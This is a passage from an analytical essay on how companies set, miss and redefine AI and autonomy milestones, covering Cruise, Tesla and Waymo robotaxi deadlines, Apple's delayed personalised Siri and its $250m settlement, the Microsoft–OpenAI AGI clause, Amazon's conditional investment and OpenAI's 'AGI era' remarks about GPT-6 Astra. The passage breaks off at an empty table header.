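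Three companies are too few to isolate the effect of announcing a launch date. Waymo uses laser sensors and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo also started earlier and had a parent company rich enough to wait. Texas required less of robotaxi companies in 2025 than California did, and Cruise's managers had a bad relationship with regulators, which may have had nothing to do with deadlines. Any of these differences could explain why one company removed its drivers earlier or more safely than another. Cruise is an especially weak example of a rushed launch, because a human driver caused the first impact and engineers might have missed the software fault even in a slower expansion. With half as many cars, the same rare situation would have taken about twice as long to arise, but the engineers would not necessarily have found the fault before then.

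Records from inside a company would be better evidence. If they showed that managers lowered the safety threshold as a date approached, or overruled engineers who wanted more time, the date would be a likely cause of those decisions. No such records have emerged from Tesla's robotaxi programme, and Quinn Emanuel did not look for any at Cruise.

Deadlines can also help by making engineers prioritize and giving a city a reason to finish permits and train its emergency services. If robotaxis prevent most serious crashes, each unnecessary month of delay also leads to injuries they would have prevented. This is a strong argument for expanding a service like Waymo's, which has the data to support it. The argument is weaker for a service whose safety is still unknown, because a deadline also puts pressure on safety testing.

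Tesla opened invitation-only orders for the Cybercab in November, at $29,990 plus $299 a month for the self-driving software, according to 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*. Musk then set another date, saying on 3 December that Tesla would sell a few by the end of the month. He also said that Tesla had not finished the software that would let an owner recover a stuck Cybercab, which has no steering wheel.

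## Apple's personalised Siri: advertised in 2024, delayed, and settled

In June 2024, Apple previewed an improved version of Siri, its voice assistant. It advertised the new Siri as a reason to buy the iPhone 16 but never charged separately for it, so if customers paid for it, they did so through the price of the phone. Nine months after the preview, Apple announced that the new Siri would be late. The company released it in September 2026, about two years after the phone.

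### What Apple showed and what it released

Apple presented the new Siri at its annual developer conference as part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its newer devices. Its website promised three functions, in wording that survives in the National Advertising Division's *Apple Intelligence* (2025), a review of the advertising:

- **Onscreen awareness:** Siri would "understand and take action with things on your screen".
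- **Personal context:** Siri would use information on the device to find what the owner was looking for.
- **Actions in and across apps:** An owner could say "Send the email I drafted to April and Lilly", and Siri would know which email this meant and which app it was in. It could also improve a photo and then put it in a particular note.

The iPhone 16 went on sale that September without any Apple Intelligence features. Apple still advertised the new Siri heavily, including in a commercial with the actor Bella Ramsey. It then released other features through software updates, the first of them on 28 October. Tools for making images and custom emoji followed on 11 December, along with a link between Siri and ChatGPT. Priority Notifications, which moves important alerts to the top of the list, came out on 31 March 2025.

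By then Apple had abandoned its schedule for Siri. In March 2025 it said only that the personalised functions would arrive "in the coming year", according to The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m*, and it withdrew the advertisements. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in interviews that June that the company had filmed working software for the preview, but that the first version was not reliable enough to release.

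The buyers who later sued alleged that Apple had shown a fully working feature that did not exist. Their account and Federighi's conflict less than they seem to, because a filmed demonstration has to work only once, while an assistant that sends people's email has to work nearly every time. Software that works well enough to film can still be far from that reliable, and customers watching the film could not tell how far.

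### The finding on "Available Now"

The National Advertising Division (NAD), the American advertising industry's review body, opened an inquiry into Apple's claims on its own initiative and closed it on 10 April 2025. Its recommendations are not binding, though companies usually prefer to follow them.

Apple's web page had "Available Now" at the top, above descriptions of the image tools, Priority Notifications, the ChatGPT link and the three Siri functions. The NAD found that a reasonable customer would take this to mean that all of them came with the iPhone 16 at launch, but none did. Apple pointed to a small-print footnote at the bottom of the page about features arriving "in the coming months". The NAD replied that small print cannot contradict a headline.

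During the inquiry, Apple told the National Advertising Division (NAD) that the personalised Siri would miss its planned date. Apple added a bold notice under each of the three Siri claims, saying the feature was in development and would come in a future update. The NAD accepted this wording. The NAD did not judge Apple's "More Personal Siri" commercial, because Apple had permanently withdrawn it. Apple said it disagreed with the findings about the features it had since released, but would follow the recommendations.

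The new notice accurately described what the phone could do but gave no date. A customer who bought an iPhone after reading it would have struggled to say when Apple was late. Tesla's early order page created the same problem.

Apple's conduct was also less exemplary than it may look beside Tesla's. Although Apple did not announce that the new Siri had arrived, it listed the missing functions under the heading "Available Now" for months.

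### A lawsuit about the price of a missing feature

Peter Landsheft sued Apple on 19 March 2025, soon after the company announced the delay. Other buyers filed seven related cases, and by July their lawyers had combined the cases into one complaint with 69 named plaintiffs. In *Landsheft v. Apple*, the buyers argued that they would have paid less for an iPhone, or not bought one, if they had known that the advertised Siri was missing. Their claimed loss was a *price premium*, the part of the price that they paid because of the false impression.

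The buyers' experts used a consumer survey to estimate the premium at 5.5%. That is $61 a phone on an average price of about $1,110. Across roughly 37 million phones, it comes to $2.26bn, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026). The buyers' side paid for the survey and Apple never had to answer it in court, so the total is better read as the most the buyers could hope for than as a measured loss.

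Clarkson Law Firm's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2026), in which the buyers' lawyers asked the judge to accept the settlement, also sets out Apple's defences. Apple said that it had told customers from the start that the features would arrive over time, that it had delivered more than 20 Apple Intelligence features, and that people buy iPhones for many reasons unrelated to Siri.

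Apple's point that it delivered 20 features is a version of the partial-delivery argument that succeeded for Tesla in Seoul. It is a good answer to the claim that Apple Intelligence was an empty name, but a weaker answer to the complaint about Siri, because the number of features doesn't show which ones customers wanted. The buyers cited a Morgan Stanley survey in which people planning to buy a new iPhone were more interested in the upgraded Siri than in any other Apple Intelligence feature. If the survey is right, the 20 features did not include the one that mattered most to customers.

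Apple also argued that any loss disappears once a software update delivers the missing feature, and cited a 2013 case against Hewlett-Packard. This would be a powerful defence for any company that sells first and builds later, because it would owe customers nothing for the delay once it delivered. But a phone has a limited life. If a customer pays $61 extra for a feature, keeps the phone for four years and gets the feature after two, they have it for only half that time. It seems fair to count about half of the $61, or $30, as a loss even though Apple eventually delivered.

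No court ruled on any of this. The two sides reached an outline agreement in December 2025 and signed the settlement on 5 May 2026. Apple agreed to pay $250m and admitted no wrongdoing. The company said in a statement quoted in MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* that it had introduced "dozens of features" and was resolving claims about "two additional features".

Settling spared the buyers a fight over whether they could sue as a group. Apple accepted a class for the purposes of the settlement only, so nobody had to prove that 36 million people had seen the same advertisement, which could have been difficult. The buyers' own lawyers described a campaign spread over many unconventional channels, including social media, and doubts about who had seen what broke up the Tesla class five months later. Instead, each claimant has to state on the claim form that they expected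 a Siri feature when they bought the phone and did not receive it.

### What each buyer is likely to get

The settlement covers US residents who bought an eligible iPhone in the country between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, other than for resale. The eligible models are the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and every iPhone 16 model, including the 16e.

Judge Noël Wise gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 July 2026. Five of the named plaintiffs had objected that some buyers' claims were worth far more than others' and suggested dividing the class. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) rejects their argument on the ground that the Siri features have the same value on every eligible phone.

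Payments start at $25 a phone and rise to as much as $95 if few people claim. In November 2026 the buyers' lawyers estimated that claimants would probably get at least $61, unless claims jumped before the 21 December deadline (Lake, *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*, 2026). Judge Wise will hold the final hearing on 24 February 2027, and MacRumors expects payments to begin several months later (*Siri AI Settlement*, 2026).

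The lawyers may ask for up to $70m in fees, and other costs come to about $6m, which would leave roughly $174m for buyers. Dividing that sum by each level of payment per phone gives the number of phones people would have to claim for.

| Payment per phone | Share of the $1,110 average price | Phones claimed for | Share of eligible phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 2.3% | 7.0 million | 19% |
| $61 | 5.5% | 2.8 million | 8% |
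| $95 | 8.6% | 1.8 million | 5% |

The latest estimate of $61 happens to equal the premium that the buyers' experts calculated, so someone who fills in the form may get back everything they allegedly overpaid. But the payment is that high only because the settlement would pay nothing for more than nine in ten eligible phones.

Apple pays the full $250m however few people claim, because the agreement does not let it take back unclaimed money. This makes the settlement a stronger deterrent than private arbitration, but it is still small compared with the sales. The 37 million phones brought in about $41bn at the average price, so Apple is paying back around 0.6% of that, or $6.76 a phone. If the Siri advertisements raised what people were willing to pay by even 1%, Apple gained more than it is paying back, before counting its legal costs, the damage to its reputation and what it may yet owe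 to shareholders.

### The shareholders' case

South Korea's National Pension Service, one of the largest pension funds in the world, leads a separate suit on behalf of people who held Apple shares. Its *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), filed in January, names Apple, Tim Cook, Federighi and three other people as defendants. It covers losses between May 2024 and May 2025.

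Firstpost puts those losses at potentially hundreds of billions of dollars, but the Siri delays cannot account for the whole amount. The suit also accuses Apple of misleading investors about whether it was obeying a court order in its dispute with the games company Epic. Apple's share price moved for many other reasons that year too, as Apple pointed out in February 2026 when it asked the court to dismiss the case. That request was still pending in May, when the terms of the consumer settlement became public. The settlement does not affect this case or another that shareholders have brought over the same delays.

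The shareholders have more to prove than the phone buyers did. An advertisement can mislead customers without anyone intending it, but securities fraud generally requires that executives knew their statements were misleading or recklessly ignored the possibility. If the shareholders' case proceeds, Apple will have to hand over internal messages about how ready Siri was in 2024. Apple gave the phone buyers' lawyers more than 14,000 documents, but that case settled, so no trial will make them public.

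### What arrived with iOS 27

Apple announced the new assistant, now called Siri AI, in June 2026 and released it on 14 September with iOS 27, that year's iPhone software. It was still labelled a beta and was available only in some languages and regions (AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026)). Apple added more languages in October.

PhoneArena's *Apple iOS 27 Beta 3* confirms that all the phones in the settlement can run the personalised Siri, an important difference from Tesla's Hardware 3 cars. A new option to adjust the expressiveness of Siri's voice needs more memory than the iPhone 16 has, but Apple had not promised that option in 2024.

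Personal context is the easiest of the three functions to match with the 2024 promise. Appleosophy's *‘Most iCloud+ subscription plans’ to get increased daily usage limits* reports that Apple announced it by name in June 2026. The evidence on actions across apps is less direct. *Apple is testing daily usage limits for more complex Siri AI interactions* (2026), from the aggregator gen-ai.news, reports that Siri AI handles requests with several steps that draw on personal context. Finding a draft email and sending it would be such a request, but it could take place within a single app, whereas the photo example involved moving between apps. For onscreen awareness, there is little evidence beyond the general description of Siri AI as the long-delayed assistant, which implies that the function is there but does not show how well it works. Apple has clearly delivered a large part of what it advertised,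 but tests of the three functions are needed to establish whether it has delivered all of it. The beta label suggests that Apple does not consider the work finished.

Apple's 2024 claims did not mention usage limits, but the company now says on its support site that it will limit how much people can use some features of the new Siri and Apple Intelligence, and will sell increased access. Apple introduced the scheme on 16 November in a test version of its software, iOS 27.3 beta 2. Each device gets a free daily allowance for features that run on Apple's servers, and subscribers to iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service, get between two and twenty times as much (Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026)).

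Apple has not said how large the free allowance is. According to a leak reported in *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%* (Chawake, 2026), free users would go from 320 requests a day to 20. *How Siri AI's Daily Limits Work in iOS 27.3* (Levytam, 2026) gives the same number but calls the units "tokens". If a complicated request uses several tokens, free users would get fewer than 20 requests a day. Both reports concern unfinished software, and Apple may change the numbers before release.

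According to gen-ai.news, simple commands such as setting a timer would stay unlimited, while the limits would apply to requests that draw on personal context. If so, Apple is limiting what it advertised to iPhone 16 buyers. The limits do rather badly on the four questions about changed promises. Apple introduced them on its own and after the sale, it gains lower server costs and more subscriptions from them, and the people who bought phones in 2024 had no say. In their May filing, the lawyers had mentioned, as a point in the settlement's favour, that Apple expected to deliver further Siri features "at no additional cost".

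How much this matters depends on the final allowance. Most people probably don't ask their phone to do 20 complicated things a day, and for them Apple would keep its promise with a free allowance of that size. Someone who bought the phone so that an assistant could work through their email all day would have a stronger complaint. Servers cost money each time somebody uses them, so some limit is reasonable, but Apple could have mentioned one when it was selling the phones.

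### Why Apple admitted the delay

From December 2024, Siri could pass questions to ChatGPT, which made it noticeably more capable. Apple could have presented this as the new Siri and declared success early.

Customers would have quickly found out whether the advertised functions worked. An owner could say "Send the email I drafted to April and Lilly", see whether the email went, and compare the result with Apple's commercials, which had shown what the functions were meant to do. Self-driving is harder to judge, because a car that completes nine trips out of ten looks self-driving on most days, and the maker can argue about roads, weather and supervision. Apple had also shown everybody much the same functions, so it could not easily claim that it had promised different things to different groups of buyers.

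Reputation probably mattered too. Apple sells new phones every year, largely to people who already own one, so it has credibility to protect, like the stronger firm in Choi and colleagues' model. That can't fully explain the delay, since Tesla also wants its customers to come back. Apple also had less to lose from a delay. The iPhone sold well for other reasons, the company could afford to keep working on Siri, and an assistant that sent private messages to the wrong person might have hurt it more than a late one.

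Apple was also under outside pressure, because the NAD was already examining whether "Available Now" was true when Apple told the reviewers that Siri would be late. The NAD's decision does not include the date the inquiry began, so it is hard to say whether Apple would have corrected its website as soon without the inquiry.

Apple announced the delay in March 2025. By then the advertisements had run for about six months, including the Christmas season, and Apple had already sold most of the phones that the settlement covers. Its executives may have believed until then that Siri was nearly ready, in which case they admitted the problem promptly. But if they knew in the autumn that it was not, they let the advertisements run while customers were buying. Evidence of what they knew is most likely to come out in the shareholders' case.

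## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, and what OpenAI said after it ended

Microsoft could negotiate with OpenAI, whereas Tesla's and Apple's customers could only accept the companies' promises or buy something else. Microsoft put more than $13bn into OpenAI from 2019 onwards (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*) and received rights to OpenAI's technology and a share of its revenue. Under the terms in force until April 2026, some of those rights and payments would have ended once OpenAI reached AGI, so the companies needed a way to decide whether it had. They changed the method in 2023 and 2025, then removed the need for one with a new contract in 2026.

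### From a board decision to a fixed date

When OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment in July 2019, it said that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from that phrase to its end. Microsoft could use what OpenAI built before AGI but had no claim on what came after. OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, using the definition in its charter. Under the 2019 term, as The Decoder describes it, OpenAI could then cut off Microsoft's access to its technology, and Microsoft had no right to object.

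This let one party both define AGI and decide when it had arrived, but the clause had a respectable purpose. OpenAI's stated mission is to make AGI benefit all of humanity, and a licence that stopped at AGI would keep the most powerful technology out of a single investor's hands. The risk to Microsoft probably also looked remote in 2019. OpenAI said at the time that it preferred licensing to building a product, because a product would change its focus.

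In 2023 the companies added a second concept, "sufficient AGI". WIRED reported in June 2025 that this meant a system able to earn a set amount of profit, and that Microsoft had to approve any claim by OpenAI to have built one. The Information had already reported the amount, about $100bn, in December 2024, based on documents OpenAI had given investors.

The $100bn figure makes sense as protection for an investor, though Willison quotes it with some disbelief. OpenAI had capped the total profit that its earliest backers could receive, and those caps added up to roughly $100bn. Under this test, Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI had a system that could generate enough profit to pay the early investors everything they were due. The test is a poor measure of general intelligence because a narrow system that was very good at placing advertisements might earn $100bn without being able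 to do most jobs.

The reported wording also required only "the ability to generate" the $100bn profit. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI did not expect to make any annual profit until 2029, so actually earning $100bn could have taken many years. OpenAI could have claimed the ability much earlier based on a forecast, and Microsoft would then have had to decide whether to believe it.

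Accounts differ on how the two tests worked together. The Information wrote that OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it met the profit test. WIRED's source said that the board could still declare AGI by itself under the charter definition, which would cut Microsoft off from the AGI system and the revenue from it. According to that source, only "sufficient AGI" needed Microsoft's approval. Nolan also wrote that, before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had achieved AGI. The second version fits better with Microsoft's fight over the clause in 2025, because Microsoft would have had much less reason to fight if it could already veto any declaration.

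On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but "an independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would also lose less when AGI arrived than under the earlier terms, because it would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and the announcement gave no other end date. Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the right to offer developers access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, would also last until AGI.

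Six months later the clause was gone. OpenAI (2026) announced new terms on 27 April. It pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage as before but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and The Verge both took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause had ended, and OpenAI's president confirmed this in September.

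| Version | Who decided | Test | Who could object | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | The charter definition | Nobody | Microsoft's access to OpenAI's later technology |
| 2023, "sufficient AGI" | OpenAI, with Microsoft's approval | Ability to generate about $100bn in profits | Microsoft | Microsoft's rights, though reports give few details |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an independent panel | A definition in the contract, which the announcement left out | The panel | Revenue share, exclusivity and, before the end of 2030, research rights |
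| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nobody | Nothing: payments run through 2030 and the licence through 2032 |

The final change does well on the four questions about altered promises. Both companies agreed to it, no declaration was pending, and both gained something. Microsoft can count on payments through 2030, up to the cap, whatever OpenAI builds, and it no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI got the cap and can now sell all its products through any cloud provider. The companies did not loosen or tighten the definition of AGI, because they no longer needed it.

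### Why OpenAI gained from an early date and Microsoft from a late one

Some invented figures show what a declaration could have been worth under the October 2025 terms. Suppose OpenAI takes in $50bn a year and pays Microsoft 20% of it, or $10bn. If the panel verifies AGI at the end of 2027 instead of the end of 2030, OpenAI avoids paying Microsoft $30bn. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the October deal, so it could recover up to $8bn of that through the value of its shares. It would still be about $22bn worse off, so its stake reduced the conflict between the two companies but left most of it in place.

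The panel reduced but did not remove OpenAI's incentive to declare early. If OpenAI put the chance of a favourable verdict at 30%, a declaration would still be worth 0.3 × $30bn = $9bn to it, before legal costs and the embarrassment of a refusal. If the board could decide alone, a declaration would be worth the full $30bn. Microsoft had the opposite incentive, since each year the question stayed unsettled was worth $10bn in payments to it.

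The two chief executives' beliefs matched these interests. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Futurism, Satya Nadella of Microsoft doubted that OpenAI or anyone else would reach AGI, while Sam Altman of OpenAI believed his company was close to being able to declare it. The charter's definition is so vague that both men may have been sincere.

The disagreement became urgent in 2025 because each company could hurt the other. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more ordinary company, which would make it easier to raise capital and eventually to list its shares. Microsoft could veto the change, and in June 2025 The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that it was withholding approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed. OpenAI could threaten to declare that it had achieved AGI. According to Nolan, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would prematurely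 present one high-performing model as AGI.

The October deal gave OpenAI its restructuring and the funding from SoftBank and others that depended on it. Microsoft did not get the clause removed, but it got extended rights and the panel, which Nolan judged a win for Microsoft. As OpenAI described the terms, the panel would verify a declaration OpenAI had made, and nothing in the description let the panel or Microsoft start the process. If OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it, the panel would have had nothing to verify. That suited Microsoft, which had more to lose from an early declaration than from a late one.

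### The "Five Levels" paper

A contract that depends on how a term is defined can also discourage a company from publishing a definition. In July 2024 OpenAI's five-level scale for measuring AI progress became public. Its top level was AI that could do the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the scale left it unclear where superintelligence belonged.

According to WIRED's June 2025 report, OpenAI researchers had also written a paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", that was close to publication in late 2024. It described a spectrum of abilities instead of giving a single definition of AGI. People familiar with the matter said the paper's specific claims about future systems could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later. One said the partnership with Microsoft had come up as a barrier to publishing it. OpenAI denied holding the ideas back to protect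 the partnership and called the paper an early attempt at terminology, not scientific research. Another source said the paper had fallen short of technical standards.

Publishing the paper could have caused trouble for OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI had published it and placed its best model on the second of five levels. If the board declared AGI eighteen months later, Microsoft's lawyers would ask which level the new model had reached, and why the company had never mentioned that AGI began there. OpenAI would have to reconcile its declaration with its own scale. Without a published scale, the board could apply the charter's much looser wording. Similarly, the seller in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account avoids proposing a clause about rain because it would expose a weakness.

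WIRED's evidence comes from anonymous sources, and OpenAI disputes the most important part. It is fairly good evidence that some people at OpenAI had the contract in mind when they discussed the paper, but weak evidence that the contract was the reason it went unpublished. Papers often go unpublished because colleagues think they aren't good enough. If the contract did play a part, it helped deprive researchers and governments of a detailed scale from one of the few organisations able to test it against unreleased models.

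### An expert panel with no known members

The 2025 panel came closer to an outside judge than anything in the Tesla or Apple cases, because Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in advance that someone other than themselves would have to check whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Tesla's directors, who certify Musk's milestones, represent one side of the bargain, and the courts examined FSD only after customers had waited for years.

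Very little else is known about the panel. In its announcement, OpenAI did not name the members or the test they would apply, or explain who would choose them, what evidence they would see, or whether OpenAI could try again after a refusal. On 27 February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement, which Willison quotes, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged, but they did not give the definition. The clause ended two months later, before OpenAI had made any declaration for the panel to verify.

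Without a precise test, the choice of experts could have determined the result. In September 2026, Musser interviewed three researchers for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, and they would have made a divided panel. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which could do things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people do after reading far less. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of the term AGI, found after using OpenAI's newest model that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

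Agüera y Arcas might have verified a declaration in 2023, while Bach would probably still refuse, and all three have thought seriously about the question for years. A panel can protect against a party that misapplies an agreed test, but if the experts have to supply the test themselves, the parties will argue over who appoints them instead. The contract may have avoided this problem with a definition as concrete as the $100bn figure. The panel would then have had a much narrower job, and its members' views on intelligence would hardly have mattered.

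### Amazon's $35bn

Another large investment in OpenAI appeared for a while to depend on a breakthrough in AI. OpenAI announced $110bn of new funding in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) on 27 February 2026, the same day as its joint statement with Microsoft. Amazon would provide $50bn of this, with $15bn at first and another $35bn "when certain conditions are met", according to a separate announcement by OpenAI and Amazon.

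The companies did not publish the conditions. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* reported, from an analysis of related documents, that Amazon would pay if OpenAI met undisclosed conditions or listed its shares before 2029. EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*, relying on GeekWire's reading of official filings, gave the deadline as 31 December 2028. According to 张's Chinese summary, *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, the Financial Times later described the conditions as a stock listing or a major AI breakthrough.

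A stock listing was therefore one of the conditions. The other may have been AGI, but "a major AI breakthrough" could also mean something much more specific. According to these accounts, either condition would have been enough, so OpenAI could have collected the money by listing its shares, without convincing anyone that it had made a breakthrough.

OpenAI did neither, but Amazon still invested the $35bn. 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, citing Amazon's quarterly filing, reports that Amazon invested $13.7bn of it in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3bn after the quarter ended. By 31 July Amazon had paid the full $50bn and held roughly 5% of OpenAI (Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*).

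The April renegotiation with Microsoft seems to have mattered more than either condition. Microsoft had considered legal action over whether OpenAI's agreement with Amazon broke its own contract with OpenAI, 张 writes, and Amazon agreed to pay in full only after the new terms let its cloud business serve OpenAI. Amazon had a good deal to gain, since OpenAI had committed to using two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's Trainium chips, and the two companies planned to develop customised models for Amazon's products.

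Amazon's decision was a waiver, which is very different from definitional drift because it didn't require anyone to pretend that OpenAI had made a breakthrough. The conditions protected Amazon as the payer, and a company may give up its own protection if it thinks the deal is worth it. Tesla's prepaying customers had no comparable choice, since Tesla already had their money when it changed the feature list.

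By September 2026, the revenue share no longer depended on AGI and Amazon had paid, so OpenAI no longer stood to gain or lose under any known contract by saying that it had reached AGI.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September. At a press briefing before the launch, Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had a contractual trigger and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange from a report by The New Stack.

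OpenAI did not formally declare that Astra was AGI, but it got headlines as if it had, and journalists disagreed about who had made the claim. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company regarded Astra as the likely start of AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling it AGI and that Brockman was giving a personal view. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Brockman left it "up to the reader to decide" before adding, "I think we're there."

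A few days earlier, Altman had told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and that he would call it "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hermes, 2026, in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*). In July, he had said on another podcast that AGI was "very close" and that the earlier GPT-5.6 model was near the threshold (龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*). These remarks don't strictly contradict each other, since a person can think that a poorly defined threshold is near and also that it doesn't matter. But Altman stopped treating the threshold as important just as OpenAI was about to launch a model that might have crossed it.

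Astra works directly in browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs, much as a person would. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes it formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. Astra can also lay out a circuit board in engineering software and fill in a draft tax return from a wage statement, and it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

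OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's scores as 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can solve unfamiliar problems, while the average human tester scored 48% (TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026)).

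### Why Brockman said it in September

The simplest explanation is that Astra was good enough to be called AGI. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, promised that "anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you". If that is even roughly true, Astra can do much of the work of office workers, programmers and analysts. The timing also fits, because in July, three months after the clause ended, Altman would say only that AGI was very close. If the end of the clause had been the whole reason, OpenAI could have called GPT-5.6 AGI.

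How convincing the explanation is depends on which definition of AGI Astra has to meet. Constantin gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and Astra has a strong case for meeting it. Nolan's 2025 version was AI that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. OpenAI's charter is stricter than both because it requires systems to outperform humans and doesn't limit the work to cognitive tasks, so nursing, plumbing and farming also count. Software that works through a computer can do little of that work directly. The looser versions are journalists' summaries, so they don't prove that OpenAI changed its definition, but people reading about the same launch could easily have judged Astra by different tests.

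TechRepublic noted that the launch materials also left out a score on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark for economically valuable work. That would have been the most relevant result, because the charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and a company making a careful case that it had met that definition would presumably have started there. OpenAI did report leading results on other tests of computer tasks across professions, which partly makes up for the omission.

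The other scores are impressive but can't settle the question either. TechRepublic reports that Nvidia reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 by giving a rival model, Claude Opus 5, extra memory and tools. The model scored roughly 30% on its own. If a perfect score on that test were enough for AGI, Nvidia would have reached it before Astra.

The end of the AGI clause better explains why Brockman spoke so loosely than why he spoke when he did. Before April, if OpenAI's president had said that AGI had arrived, people would have immediately asked whether the company was starting the contractual process. Microsoft would have wanted an answer, and so would Amazon if its breakthrough condition meant AGI. A reporter asked almost the same question in September, and Brockman could dismiss it because the trigger no longer existed.

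The clause had made careless talk about AGI risky, but it had also rewarded a declaration. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could have ended its revenue-share obligation by declaring AGI, if the panel agreed. If Brockman had believed in 2025 that OpenAI had reached AGI, he would have had a strong financial reason to declare it and seek the panel's agreement. The April deal removed that reward along with the risk. OpenAI still had a reason to mention AGI for publicity, but no reason to submit the claim to anyone who might reject it. Brockman's statement reads very much like one made under those incentives.

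A possible stock listing could also have encouraged him. The restructuring had been partly preparation for one, and 张 puts OpenAI's value at about $852bn. A remark that raised that valuation by only 1% would be worth about $8.5bn to shareholders. Siegler reads the statement as marketing, and was disappointed that OpenAI was so flippant about a term it had done so much to inflate.

There is less evidence for this motive than for the other two. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra found that investors tend to ignore announcements a company can easily take back, and "I think we're there" is very easy to take back. A company trying to sell shares on the strength of AGI would also be unlikely to want its chief executive to call the term irrelevant marketing in the same week, as Altman did, though the two speakers may not have coordinated. Siegler thought the claim could backfire by feeding public hostility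 to AI, which would not help a listing.

The three explanations are compatible, and the first two matter most. Astra was capable enough that Brockman's claim was not absurd, and the April contract let him make it without starting a dispute worth billions. The listing may also have tempted him, but nothing OpenAI has said or published shows that it did. A prospectus would provide better evidence, because American companies can be liable to investors for false statements in the documents they publish when they list. If OpenAI writes there that it has achieved AGI, and gives the definition it used, the claim will again put money at risk.

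## OpenAI's automated research intern: a dated target judged by the company that set it

Three days after launching Astra, OpenAI announced that it had also met its target of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The claim appears in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on how its researchers use coding agents, AI programs that write code, run it and act on the results.

OpenAI pre-announced the intern rather than preselling it, since nobody had prepaid. The announcement still helped OpenAI make its case for spending, because it gave investors who believed in the intern another reason to pay for data centres. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set the target in a livestream on 28 October 2025, the day the company completed its restructuring, as Bellan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*. In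 the same livestream, OpenAI (2025) put its commitments for computing infrastructure at about $1.4 trillion, and Altman said the company would need much more if Pachocki's research succeeded.

Missing the target would have done OpenAI little harm. It had no customers to refund, and Altman had written the day after the livestream that "we may totally fail at this goal", in a post that timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces. But OpenAI would also have risked little by interpreting the target generously, since no court or regulator was likely to object.

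### How the description of the intern changed

| Date | Who | What the intern would do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
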